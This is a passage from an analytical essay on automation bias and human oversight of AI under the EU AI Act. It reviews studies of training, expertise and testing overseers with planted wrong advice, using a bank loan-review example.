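None of the long follow-ups included a refresher, so they show roughly what remains after an employer runs a course once. Repetition probably helps. In three of the four studies in Korteling's review that tested it, playing a training game twice reduced bias more than playing once. In one of these, the advantage of the second session appeared only after 12 weeks. A bank that tested its reviewers on the last day of a course might therefore wrongly conclude that a second session was a waste of money.

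The employee reviews refusals every day, but this repetition maintains her skill at catching errors only if she encounters them regularly. If one refusal in five is wrong, she has 40 chances a month to catch an error. If the vendor improves the system until one in fifty is wrong, she has four, and she mostly practices confirming correct proposals. She may also never learn which errors she missed.

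A month-long experiment with a chatbot suggests that working with a reliable system does little to teach people to do the task without it. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, asked 67 people to judge whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. The participants then discussed each item with a chatbot that searched the web and argued for the correct answer. Afterwards they judged new items alone.

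Conversations with the chatbot improved accuracy on the items discussed by 21 per cent on average. But participants were 15.3 per cent less accurate in the fourth week than at the start when they judged new items alone after the conversations. Their accuracy before each conversation did not change significantly over that period. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people failed to learn than that the chatbot made them less accurate, especially as each test had only four new items.

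Before the study, Rani and colleagues had also removed the six news items that the system misjudged, so participants spent a month with little opportunity to see it fail and no practice in noticing bad answers. An employee with an accurate credit-scoring system is in much the same position. This is why it makes sense to work regularly without AI, as Mitchell and colleagues propose. If the employee assessed ten applications a week without seeing the system's proposal, she would at least keep practising the judgement she needs when a proposal is wrong.

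### Which of the claims the evidence supports

The effects of debiasing training shrink over time, but the evidence is against the common claim that training is pointless because nothing survives. About three-quarters of the effect remained after two or three months in the game experiments, and about half after six months in the Spanish schools. Some effects lasted as long as anyone has measured them, though the 16-month result comes from a small, self-selected group.

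The claim that debiasing does not transfer is harder to judge. Training often helps with new questions of a familiar kind, and with the same kind of problem in an unfamiliar story. The best evidence on transfer to a different task in a realistic setting is one study without random assignment that found a clear benefit only in students who had trained within the previous three days. That is too little evidence to show whether training transfers. Designers of oversight systems should assume that transfer will be weak until someone shows otherwise.

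Long-term retention appears to be untested for automation bias. A study published since the 2021 table may have tested it, but none of the experiments on AI advice or automated aids described earlier followed trained and untrained people for even two weeks. The little direct evidence on transfer is discouraging. When the Berlin students learned that their aid could miss a fault, the lesson did not carry over to its wrong diagnoses, even on the same day.

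Training against automation bias may well fade faster than the training in these studies. Students have no reason in daily life to waste money just because they have already spent some, whereas the bank's employee has more reason to trust the system after every correct proposal. In one Berlin experiment, trust recovered from an early failure after about 20 correct diagnoses. The employee would see 20 correct refusals in two or three working days. The students in that experiment did keep checking, but their session lasted only two hours.

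On the other hand, Kahneman's objection about cues may apply less to a specific lesson. A business case contains no cue for a student to think about confirmation bias. But if the employee has learned that the system counts settled debts as unpaid, every refusal that cites an unpaid debt reminds her to look for a letter. A general warning that AI makes mistakes applies equally to every file, so it doesn't help her recognize which ones to check.

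A bank could test fairly cheaply how much of the training lasts and whether it carries over from the classroom to the job. It could train half its reviewers now and the rest in six months, plant wrong refusals in everyone's ordinary queue just before the second group's course, and compare the two groups.

### When the tool changes

A serious disadvantage of the specific lesson is that it applies only to one system with one fault. In the earlier example, it helped the employee choose which 50 refusals to check each month, because most of the wrong refusals were among the 60 that cited an unpaid debt.

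Suppose the vendor releases a new version that handles settled debts much better but misjudges the income of self-employed applicants. Only 20 of its 200 proposed refusals are wrong. Two of those 20 errors are among the 60 refusals that cite an unpaid debt, and 15 are among the 50 refusals of self-employed applicants.

| Where she makes her 50 checks | Wrong refusals found, old version | Wrong refusals found, new version |
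|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 5 |
| Refusals that cite an unpaid debt | 25 | 1.7 |

If nobody tells her about the change, she will do worse than a colleague who never took the course. This is more likely if she remembers the course well, because she will still be applying what she learned. If she had a new lesson on self-employed applicants, she could check all 50 of those refusals and find 15 of the 20 errors.

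Training should therefore be timed to changes in the tool at least as much as to the calendar. An annual course in March is of little use if the vendor changes the system in April. A short update on the day of the change would be better. The vendor would have to supply much of the content, since the bank may take months to discover a new pattern of errors on its own. If the vendor doesn't know the pattern either, reviewers could check a random sample of files for the first few weeks until they find one.

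Staff who use several tools, or who change them every few months, also need a habit that does not depend on any one fault, such as reading the evidence before the proposal or asking what information the system lacked. Sellier and colleagues suggest that transfer may be easier when people learn a strategy in general terms and then practise it on different kinds of problem. Bishop and colleagues' course similarly mixed cases throughout the semester. A bank could mix practice files from its credit-scoring and fraud-detection systems, with different errors in each and no hint about which error to expect. No study of automation bias has yet tested whether a habit learned this way would persist when a third system is introduced.

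## Do competence and authority protect an overseer?

Article 26(2) requires overseers to have competence, authority and support as well as training, so it could reduce automation bias even where training achieves little. An employee's authority to overturn a refusal, for example, lasts until someone withdraws it, even if she forgets what she learned on a course. Much of the evidence on competence, authority and support is weak, because it compares people who already differed in many ways before they were studied.

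Competence could mean that the employee at the bank understands lending or that she understands AI. The evidence that knowledge protects an overseer is somewhat better for knowledge of the field than for knowledge of AI.

### Knowledge of the subject

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people from Prolific, a site that recruits research participants. Everyone first studied guidelines on praising pupils effectively, for example by crediting effort instead of talent. They then judged whether tutors' messages to pupils followed the guidelines. They judged some messages alone and others with a label from the language model GPT-4, which was right for 16 messages in 20.

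| | Tutors | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance: wrong when the label was wrong | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Wrong on messages of this kind without AI | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Under-reliance: wrong when the label was right | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Wrong on messages of this kind without AI | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Correct overall with the label | 70.3% | 74.2% |

The tutors resisted wrong labels better than the other participants did. But the overreliance figures exaggerate the AI's influence on both groups, because people misjudged these hard messages about half the time without help. The wrong labels raised the error rate by roughly 14 percentage points for the tutors and 22 for the other participants.

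The tutors also rejected more of the correct labels than the online participants did. Over 100 messages, they made about two fewer errors where the label was wrong and about six more where it was right. Anyone who had copied every label would have scored 80 per cent, higher than either group.

This experiment probably did not compare experts with novices. The tutors were 22 years old on average, and without AI they judged the messages no better than the online participants did. The tutors may simply have trusted their own judgement more. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, conclude from earlier research that experts discount advice mainly because they are confident in their own competence. Such confidence protects people from bad advice, but it also makes them discount good advice.

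The tutors' advantage also shrank when GPT-4 gave written reasons for its label. Their overreliance rose to 75.0 per cent, compared with 79.7 per cent for the online participants, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) is more favourable to expertise. It tries to explain why nine of the studies it surveyed found automation bias and four did not. All four studies without the bias tested experts on tasks that matched their ordinary work. Three studies of experts doing their usual tasks did find the bias, but their evidence was much weaker than that in the other studies that found it. Most of the clear cases came from paid online workers judging matters they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

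This is an informal count of a few studies, and Ziadeh and Knoche sort the nine into groups that add up to ten. Their explanation is also mainly about motivation. Online workers earn more by finishing quickly, whereas a doctor testing a tool for her own clinic has a reason to look closely. If motivation makes the difference, an expert bored with her job might do no better than an online worker.

Experts can still be misled on familiar work. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for patients described in writing. Half the clinicians had prescribed these drugs for ten years or more. A panel of specialists had rated the options, and a clinician who always chose the best drug would score 1. The clinicians scored 0.36 without advice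 and 0.30 when the recommendation was wrong. Correct recommendations raised the score only to 0.38, a difference that could be due to chance.

A bank should therefore want reviewers who understand lending, but it cannot assume that someone with a long career will catch the system's errors. It would learn more by testing candidates on practice files.

### Knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) is the largest study of how knowledge of AI relates to reliance on it. It covered about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

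Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI, based on quiz answers, experience of using or programming AI, and how much the person had heard about it. After AI advice, people with the least background changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that people who know a little about AI are overconfident in it, while people who know a lot are aware of its limits.

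The 16 per cent is the least certain of these figures because it is a statistical model's estimate for people at the top of the scale, where there were few participants. Only 25 people in the study answered both quiz questions correctly.

The figures also count every change of answer, including corrections, so a lower figure is not necessarily better. The share of changes that were corrections is more useful. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, corrections made up about half of the changes prompted by AI advice for those with little background in AI, and nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. This suggests that people with more background were better at telling when to follow the AI.

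The sevenfold difference that Puppart and Aru cite comes from the study by Jacobs and colleagues, in which the clinicians most familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the least familiar. But two-thirds of the recommendations were right, and clinicians more familiar with machine learning were less accurate but more confident.

Five per cent is also suspiciously low, because picking at random from the 24 drugs that the specialists rated would have matched the recommendation about 4 per cent of the time. Yet the clinicians who reported more familiarity also rated the recommendations as more helpful. Some clinicians may have answered the online survey carelessly to get the $20 gift card.

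Even a clear correlation between knowing about AI and catching errors would not show that teaching people about AI helps them catch more. The bank's reviewers who know most about AI may catch the most wrong refusals because they are curious people who also read files to the end, and a course would give their colleagues the knowledge without the curiosity. Or causation may run the other way, if a reviewer who keeps finding strange refusals starts reading about how the system works. To separate these explanations, the bank would have to choose at random who takes the course.

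If the relationship in Horowitz and Kahn's curve were causal, a short course that took people from no background to a little would make them change their answers more often after AI advice. Only a much longer education would make them do so less often.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a later study, used the same aircraft task to compare 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong AI suggestion in 3.9 per cent of all the trials analysed and the public in 9.0 per cent. After adjusting for differences such as age and sex, the study found that the cadets switched to about 8 per cent of the wrong suggestions in these rounds and the public to about 18 per cent.

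The cadets learn about AI in their course and knew much more about it than the public did. But once the analysis controlled for whether someone was a cadet, neither background in AI nor skill at the task significantly predicted who followed wrong advice. The cadets were better at the task, identifying 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 per cent, about the level of chance. The academy also selects its students, and the cadets took the test three years after the public. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove that training made the difference.

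They also report that cadets rejected right advice in 44 per cent of trials and the public in 45 per cent. Only about half of the suggestions were right, so both groups would have had to reject roughly nine right suggestions in ten, which is hard to believe. The figures make more sense if they include people who had given the right answer before the AI agreed with them and so had nothing to change. It is therefore unclear whether the cadets were more discerning than the public or just more reluctant to change their minds.

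### Four conditions for effective oversight

An employee who understands lending and AI may still have no way to stop a wrong loan refusal. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and argue that a person can do this effectively only under four conditions. The table applies these conditions to the bank and compares them with Article 26(2).

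| Condition | What it means for the employee | Closest term in Article 26(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the relevant facts | She knows enough to recognise a wrong refusal and what to do about it | Competence, training |
| Power to intervene | She can overturn the refusal, and her decision takes effect | Authority |
| Self-control | She is alert and free enough to choose a course of action and carry it out | Support, on a generous reading |
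| Fitting intentions | She wants to catch wrong refusals, and gives other interests their proper weight | None |

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off their list of conditions. In their view, competence means knowing what a task requires and being able to do it, so it makes a person more likely to meet the conditions but does not replace any of them. An expert lender who has not slept, or whose work is so dull that anyone's mind would wander, lacks self-control in their sense.

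They read Article 26(2) as requiring access to the facts and power to intervene. An override button provides that power only if pressing it changes what happens to the applicant. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, suggests that authority also affects how overseers see their own role. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less connected to the drone's crash, than participants who had one. These findings concern feelings rather than error rates, but an employee who believes her decisions change nothing has little reason to check an applicant's file.

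If "support" in Article 26(2) includes breaks and a manageable workload, the article could extend to self-control. Nothing in the text corresponds to fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues suggest that the prospect of large fines encourages people to comply, but the bank would pay the fine, and the employee may never hear of it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that satisfying, motivating work could make the right intentions more likely, though a designer may not be able to stop someone whose interests conflict with the job.

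Such conflicts can be part of the job itself. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who has to invite the best candidates and also watch for unfairness in the AI's shortlist. If the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the manager cannot do both duties well. The bank's employee faces a similar conflict if her manager wants few bad loans and the Act calls for few wrong refusals.

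### Professionals who knew that the AI discriminated

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested experienced staff in this position. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany play applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, to represent job performance. They were also lent 100 units of play money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to return to the lender.

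The researchers then trained AI models to predict from personal details who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version ignored both gender and nationality.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the two countries each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw the fair AI's recommendations and 477 saw the generic AI's. The researchers told the last group that the AI took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also showed this group how each characteristic had affected each recommendation.

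These professionals had much of what Article 26(2) requires. They worked in the relevant field, knew about the system's fault and could choose either applicant. Yet they followed the generic AI as often as their colleagues followed the fair one. Human oversight did not prevent the generic AI from introducing a bias against women or leading to discrimination against Italians.

The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because German professionals tended to prefer German applicants and Italians preferred Italians. The authority to override discriminatory recommendations also allows an overseer to override fair ones.

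All 477 people given the generic AI received the warning, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have discriminated more without it. The experiment also does not isolate automation bias from financial motives. The professionals earned more if the people they chose performed well, and the generic AI was the more accurate model in the researchers' own checks (92 per cent against 85 per cent for lending). Some participants may have fully understood the warning and followed the AI because they expected to earn more.

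This makes the experiment more relevant to a bank, where discrimination can also be profitable. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the participants, who said that they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the participants had knowledge and power, but their intentions did not fit an overseer's role, and more training or more power to override the AI would not have changed those intentions.

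Authority over individual cases also did so little because discrimination is a pattern that a single pair of applicants rarely reveals. The man in a given pair may well be the better choice, and only the record of many decisions shows that men are chosen too often. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the joint results of people and AI and giving decision-makers data on their own biases in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, their 2025 report on the same experiment. At the bank, a risk manager who reads monthly statistics could see a pattern that the employee cannot, although the manager would miss the letter about the settled debt.

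### Workload, time pressure and accountability

Ziadeh and Knoche report that people depended more on AI as tasks became more complex, with complexity usually measured by the number of variables a person has to consider. But they also found that some overloaded people stopped using the AI because it complicated their work.

Other research points to the same two reactions. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a field study of hospital radiologists in which doctors in two of three departments stopped considering AI recommendations because they found them too burdensome to evaluate. In Wolczynski and colleagues' own experiment on personal finance decisions, people who considered themselves experts accepted less of an AI's advice over time, even though all of it was appropriate. The decline was smaller when the AI sometimes withheld its advice.

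A heavy workload can therefore raise either overreliance or under-reliance. A bank that cuts the employee's daily files from 60 to 30 should expect both to fall.

The effect of time pressure alone is harder to establish. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points after AI advice and 4.1 after advice from a human analyst. But in these rounds they not only had less time but also saw less of the aircraft, which is itself a sensible reason to rely on advice. Sterz and colleagues argue that extreme time pressure can take away an overseer's power as well as her knowledge, for instance if she has only a split second to press the override button.

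Article 26(2) most obviously lacks accountability. Sterz and colleagues hypothesize that people who must explain their decisions will pay closer attention, though they may also feel more stress. The effect depends on which decisions people have to explain. If the employee must file a report when she overturns a refusal but not when she confirms one, the easiest way to avoid paperwork is to agree with the system. If she doubts that her reasons would satisfy her manager, she may confirm a refusal she believes is wrong.

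The bank could make her explain every decision, but this would take most of the time she needs for checking. In the earlier example, she had 500 minutes a month, enough for 50 thorough checks of ten minutes each. Writing a two-minute note on each of 200 proposals would take 400 of those minutes and leave time for ten checks. If the bank instead asked her to explain 20 decisions a month, picked at random from both the proposals she confirmed and those she overturned, she would still have time for 46. She would not know in advance which decisions the bank would pick, so she would have a reason to take care over all of them.

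### Which overseers Article 26(2) can help

Article 26(2) is a better remedy than Article 4, mainly because Article 4 can at most change what the employee knows. Article 26(2) also gives a regulator grounds to object if the employee lacks the permission or time to act on that knowledge.

That argument rests more on the causes of automation bias than on experiments. No study described here compared overseers who had competence, training, authority and support with overseers who had only training. The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan is also a reason for caution. The physicians had medical expertise, were free to ignore ChatGPT and had over 12 minutes for each case, but bad advice still seems to have made them do worse.

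Article 26(2) is most likely to help overseers who know their subject, can check a proposal against evidence in front of them and lack only the time or permission to act on what they find. A loan reviewer with a settlement letter in the file is one example. The Article helps much less when the evidence is a matter of opinion, as with an applicant's "stability", or when the fault shows up only in statistics. It helps least when the employer profits from the system's errors, because a bank can give an overseer the required competence, training, authority and support and still reward her for agreeing with the system.

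Many people who use AI at work are in a different position from the overseer of a high-risk system. An accountant who drafts a letter with a chatbot can delete any sentence, usually has time to read the letter before sending it, and will be embarrassed if it is wrong. He has the authority and the motive to correct mistakes, so he may instead lack knowledge, such as that chatbots invent references. A literacy duty therefore addresses his problem better than it addresses the overseer's.

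## Does a legal duty produce training that works?

A duty to train staff reduces automation bias only if employers choose the right kind of training. An accountant's firm probably complies with Article 4 whether it gives him a ten-minute briefing, which can teach him that chatbots invent references, or two hours on the history of neural networks, which can teach him nothing he will use. Which kind employers choose will depend a good deal on what regulators ask to see.

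### What supervisors ask for

According to the Bundesnetzagentur, an organisation does not need an AI officer and can choose any training from self-study to a multi-stage programme, as long as its choice is "plausible and understandable". The agency advises organisations to record each measure's content, length and participants so that they can prove compliance at any time. It also recommends refresher training when the systems or their uses change.

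The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), focuses more on how organisations manage the task. Its guide *Building AI literacy* (2025) sets out a repeating cycle in which an organisation lists its AI systems, their risks and what its people already know, sets measurable goals for each role, carries out its measures and evaluates them. The AP wants organisations to start with the riskiest systems and make a named person responsible for progress. It also wants staff to feel free to learn from each other's mistakes. At the bank, this could mean telling every reviewer about each wrong refusal that one of them nearly confirmed. The guide predates the 2026 rewrite of Article 4, but the cycle does not depend on the old wording.

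The European Commission set out minimum content for AI literacy training in its 2025 questions and answers. Staff should have a general understanding of AI and the systems their organisation uses, and know the risks of those systems. People who write advertisements with ChatGPT, for example, should know that it can make things up. The Commission also thinks someone with a degree in AI would normally count as literate without further measures, depending on the tool. That is doubtful for an overseer, because a machine-learning graduate may never have seen a settlement letter. The Commission does tell organisations to check whether such people know the organisation's own systems.

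The Commission also collects examples of literacy programmes. *Helping citizens understand AI*, on data.europa.eu, counts more than 40, from companies and public bodies. Organisations describe their own programmes, and the AI Office checks the descriptions for transparency and reliability. But the Commission stresses that publishing a programme does not mean it has endorsed or evaluated it, and that copying one does not create a presumption of compliance. A bank can therefore learn what other employers do, but not whether the training improves their staff's decisions.

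The guidance includes some of what seemed to help in trials, but leaves out the most important part.

| What seemed to help in trials | What the three bodies advise |
|---|---|
| Knowing when the system is likely to be wrong | All three want staff to know the risks of the systems they use |
| Practice on cases where the system is wrong | Nothing specific, though the Bundesnetzagentur suggests role play |
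| Feedback on one's own decisions | Nothing specific |
| Repeating the training | The Bundesnetzagentur advises refreshers, the AP a repeating cycle |

The guidance has to suit a florist with a chatbot as well as a bank, but it also affects which training the bank will choose. The Bundesnetzagentur lists free online courses. If 20 reviewers each take a two-hour course, the bank uses 40 hours of staff time. Practice files with planted errors might take an expert 40 hours to prepare and each reviewer three hours to work through, for a total of 100 hours. With either option, the bank could show a supervisor a list of 20 people who had been trained.

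### What has happened since the rewrite

The new Article 4 requires the Commission to provide practical examples and the AI Board to provide recommendations. AI Campus described both as still to come when the rewrite took effect. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that member states shared their experience of AI literacy at the Board's meeting on 18 November, but does not mention any recommendations. The Board is due to meet again in early March. The practical examples do not seem to have appeared either, although the European Commission's *AI Act* page shows that the information platform meant to carry them is online. If the Commission only moves its existing collection there, organisations will get more examples of courses whose effects nobody has tested.

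No authority seems to have publicly penalised anyone under Article 4 since national supervision began in August, but that was only four months ago, and supervisors may be asking questions in private. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* relays complaints that shortages of staff and money have held back enforcement of the Act. These complaints are only weak evidence about the literacy duty, because they mainly concern the AI Office, while national authorities supervise most organisations under Article 4.

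How authorities choose their cases may matter more than how many staff they have. The Commission expects penalties to be more likely when there is proof that poor training caused an incident. The AP similarly expects a demonstrable lack of literacy to count when an incident is assessed. Focusing on incidents is a sensible use of limited resources, but it works badly in lending, where wrong refusals seldom come to light.

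### What employers provide

There is little survey data on the training that employers provide. When the AP asked Dutch organisations for input in April 2025, it found that many were still at an early stage. Often a single interested employee had taken up the subject and tried to persuade colleagues or managers. Fewer than half gave a clear yes when asked whether they monitored AI literacy, and some were still experimenting with ways to measure it. The AP assumes that many of those who replied were ahead of the field, so the average organisation was probably doing less. The AP planned a more targeted survey for 2026 but does not appear to have published results.

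UWV, the Dutch employee insurance agency, published a survey-based article on AI at work titled *AI gebruik blijft stijgen begeleiding blijft achter* ("AI use keeps rising, guidance lags behind"). The title fits the AP's impression, but neither source shows how many courses include practice with errors.

The Commission's programme for its staff gives some idea of what a large and well-informed employer considers suitable. It offers packages of recommended courses for generalists, managers and developers, learning materials for each tool, regular question-and-answer sessions and a network of colleagues who can help. This is far more than Article 4 requires, but the Commission's description does not mention exercises in which staff have to catch a wrong output.

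The effect of the duty itself is even harder to measure. Most of the companies in the Commission's AI Pact survey had trained staff before Article 4 applied, so a course held in 2026 may not be a result of the law. A researcher would have to compare similar employers inside and outside the EU, or the same employers before and after February 2025, and nobody seems to have done either.

### Attendance, quizzes and behaviour

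Employers can cheaply record attendance or survey how confident people feel, but neither measure shows whether a reviewer will open the file. The Estonian pupils' ratings of their own knowledge were unrelated to their scores. A knowledge test can also miss what people have learned or reward the wrong thing, even though it seems more objective. In the debiasing games, people's knowledge of biases faded much faster than their improved judgement.

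Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, encountered this problem while training people for robotics jobs in the US Navy. The course included six practical units on using AI, with a short quiz before and after each. Trainees also took a general AI literacy test before and after the whole course. In the second cohort, the 13 trainees improved significantly as a group on the quizzes but not on the literacy test. The first cohort showed the same pattern, though a scheduling mishap disrupted its final test.

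One explanation is that the general test measured the wrong things. The first cohort's version included a question on which research fields belong to AI, and counted proving mathematical theorems as something humans do better. Bogart and colleagues replaced many of these questions for the second cohort, but trainees still scored significantly worse on data-handling questions after the course than before it. They had practised those skills without learning the terms used in the test.

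The quizzes may also have overstated the course's effect, because trainees answered identical questions before and after each unit. With 13 people, the literacy test could have detected only a large improvement. The results therefore don't show which measure was right, and a bank could call the same course a success or a failure depending on the test it picked.

Bogart and colleagues then tried questions based on realistic problems. One described an AI model that predicts failures in aircraft landing gear, along with engineers' reports that were too vague to check the predictions against. Trainees had to work out what the vague reports meant for the model. The table shows how closely scores on each test matched performance on three practical exercises, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

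| Practical exercise | General literacy test | Scenario questions |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining one's choices in writing | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Collecting and organising images | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Choosing and labelling data to train a model | 0.43 | 0.61 |

The scenario questions did better on two exercises and worse on one. These figures come from only ten people, so a correlation of 0.61 is compatible with anything from no relation to a very close one. Scenario questions are still a sensible idea because they resemble the decisions people will have to make. But none of the exercises involved wrong advice from an AI system, so even a perfect match would not have shown that the questions test for automation bias.

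### Testing people with wrong advice

The most direct test of training is to give people wrong advice and see whether they follow it. Airport security already does something similar. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener whether she spotted them, which is feedback she seldom gets from real bags. Her employer also gets a record of what she detects.

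A bank could run a comparable drill by adding invented applications to the ordinary queue. They would need the same mix of right refusals, wrong refusals and wrongly unmarked applications as the practice files. The bank would have to give each one a hidden tag so that no invented applicant ended up in its accounts.

A drill is much more useful for judging a course than for judging one person. Suppose each reviewer gets five planted wrong refusals a month. A reviewer who catches 40 per cent of them on average will catch three or more in nearly one month in three, and will then look better than she is. With 20 reviewers, the bank has 100 decisions and can estimate their average detection rate to within roughly ten percentage points. That is enough to tell whether a course has had a substantial effect, and it gives the bank less reason to keep scores on individuals.

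*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) proposes a more complete method, the Resilience Stress Test. In its simplest form, people give their own answer, see the AI's advice and then answer again. The share of right answers after the advice minus the share before it, counting only cases where the advice was wrong, measures how far the advice misled people. Liu applied this to existing data on 244 people judging art and 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology. In each study the AI was wrong in 5 of 24 cases.

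| | Art | Dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Right before wrong advice | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Right after wrong advice | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| Change | −17.2 points | −7.1 points |
| Kept a right answer despite wrong advice | 66.6% | 85.1% |
| Corrected a wrong answer after right advice | 30.6% | 10.0% |

The dermatology group resisted wrong advice better, but it corrected only one in ten of its own mistakes when given right advice. The tasks and the people differed, so the comparison doesn't show that expertise was the cause. In the art study, people who held up better against wrong advice tended to be less accurate when the AI was right. This is why Liu insists on reporting both measures.

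Asking reviewers to answer before they see the advice also separates automation bias from lack of skill. Suppose a reviewer judges 9 of 20 planted files correctly after seeing the system's proposals. If she had 14 right beforehand, the system misled her, and practice with its errors might help. But if she had only 9 right to begin with, she probably needs to learn more about lending. Liu found something like the second case in data from 258 people planning trips. When the advice was wrong, final accuracy ranged from 21 to 72 per cent across six versions of the task, but most of this variation existed before anyone saw the advice.

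Reviewers may do better in this test than in their normal work, because deciding first can itself reduce overreliance. The bank could run the full test occasionally to diagnose problems, and use planted files in the normal queue to find out how reviewers usually behave.

Liu measures how people's performance changes over time when an AI system suddenly gets worse. In a chess experiment, the AI's advice was good 80 per cent of the time for 20 rounds and then only 20 per cent of the time. Players chose advantageous moves in 69.6 per cent of the last ten rounds before the change, 20.8 per cent of the next five and 32.8 per cent of the final five. On average, they kept 38.5 per cent of their earlier performance.

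That figure overstates how badly the players coped. They had been doing well partly because the advice was good, so their performance would have dropped somewhat when the advice turned bad, however sensibly they reacted. The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan had the same problem. A better baseline would be how people perform without any AI. With that correction, a bank could use the measure to see how long its reviewers take to notice a faulty update from a vendor.

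Liu's framework also showed the limits of one tutorial. In a study of 249 people solving logic problems, the tutorial taught participants to judge their own ability more accurately. Among those who had misjudged it, the average error fell by about a third, so an employer who measured only self-knowledge would have considered the tutorial a success. But on problems where the AI's advice was wrong, the tutorial changed accuracy by −1.4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −8.9 to 6.0), so a moderate benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

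EU institutions could encourage such tests without amending the AI Act. Uuk reports that the Commission is consulting until 15 January 2027 on a template for the fundamental rights assessments that some deployers of high-risk systems must carry out. Those deployers will have to use the finished template. Since the assessment has to describe human oversight, the Commission could use the template to ask whether deployers have tested their overseers on wrong advice and what share of it the overseers caught.

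### Other laws that require training

Some legal training duties are stricter than Article 4. EU aviation rules generally require an airline pilot to pass a check of normal, abnormal and emergency procedures every six months, usually in a simulator, and a check on an ordinary flight every year. The content is specific to the type of aircraft, and a pilot who fails cannot return to work just by having attended.

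Even this system partly trains people for the test. In 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that routinely appear in their checks. The pilots responded well when the emergencies were presented in the familiar way, but when the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied much more. The experiment didn't compare checked pilots with unchecked ones, so it doesn't measure what the checks achieve overall. Its results are still a good reason to hide planted errors in the bank's ordinary queue instead of announcing an annual exam.

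Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the government adopted in 2019 for its own departments, requires more training for systems with a greater impact. Staff must be trained in the design and function of the system they use so that they can review and explain its decisions. In the original version, departments had to provide courses for high-impact systems. For very high-impact systems, they had to provide recurring courses and a way to verify that staff had completed them. These requirements are more specific than Article 4, but the check is still on completion, not performance. No published study seems to have examined whether the directive has improved officials' decisions.

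The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers companies such as food-delivery and ride-hailing apps, is closer to Article 26(2). The people who oversee a platform's automated decisions must have the necessary competence, training and authority, including authority to override decisions. The platform must provide enough staff for this oversight and may not dismiss or discipline them for doing it. Punishing an overseer for overturning too many decisions would therefore break the law, whereas the AI Act leaves this unclear. At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate how automated decisions affect its workers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so it is too early to measure its effect.

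| | Renewal | Test of performance | Task-specific content | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 of the AI Act | Not required | No | Context must be considered | No |
| EU rules for airline pilots | Every 6 to 12 months | Yes | Yes | Only in part |
| Canada's directive (2019 version) | For very high-impact systems | No | Yes | Apparently not |
| Platform Work Directive | Not for training | No, but platforms evaluate the decisions' effects | Training must suit the role | Too early |

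Better evidence on ordinary workplace courses comes from computer security. American health-data rules require hospitals and similar organisations to run security-awareness training. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten rounds of fake phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation over eight months. Employees who had recently completed the annual course were about as likely to fall for the emails as those who had completed it longer ago. Extra training shown to people who clicked a link lowered the failure rate by less than two percentage points, and most people spent very little time on it.

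Spotting a fraudulent email is a different task from doubting a loan refusal, and comparing recent with less recent training can't show what would happen without an annual course. But the organisation had a training duty, regular courses and complete attendance records, and the researchers still had to send fake emails to find out how little recent attendance mattered.
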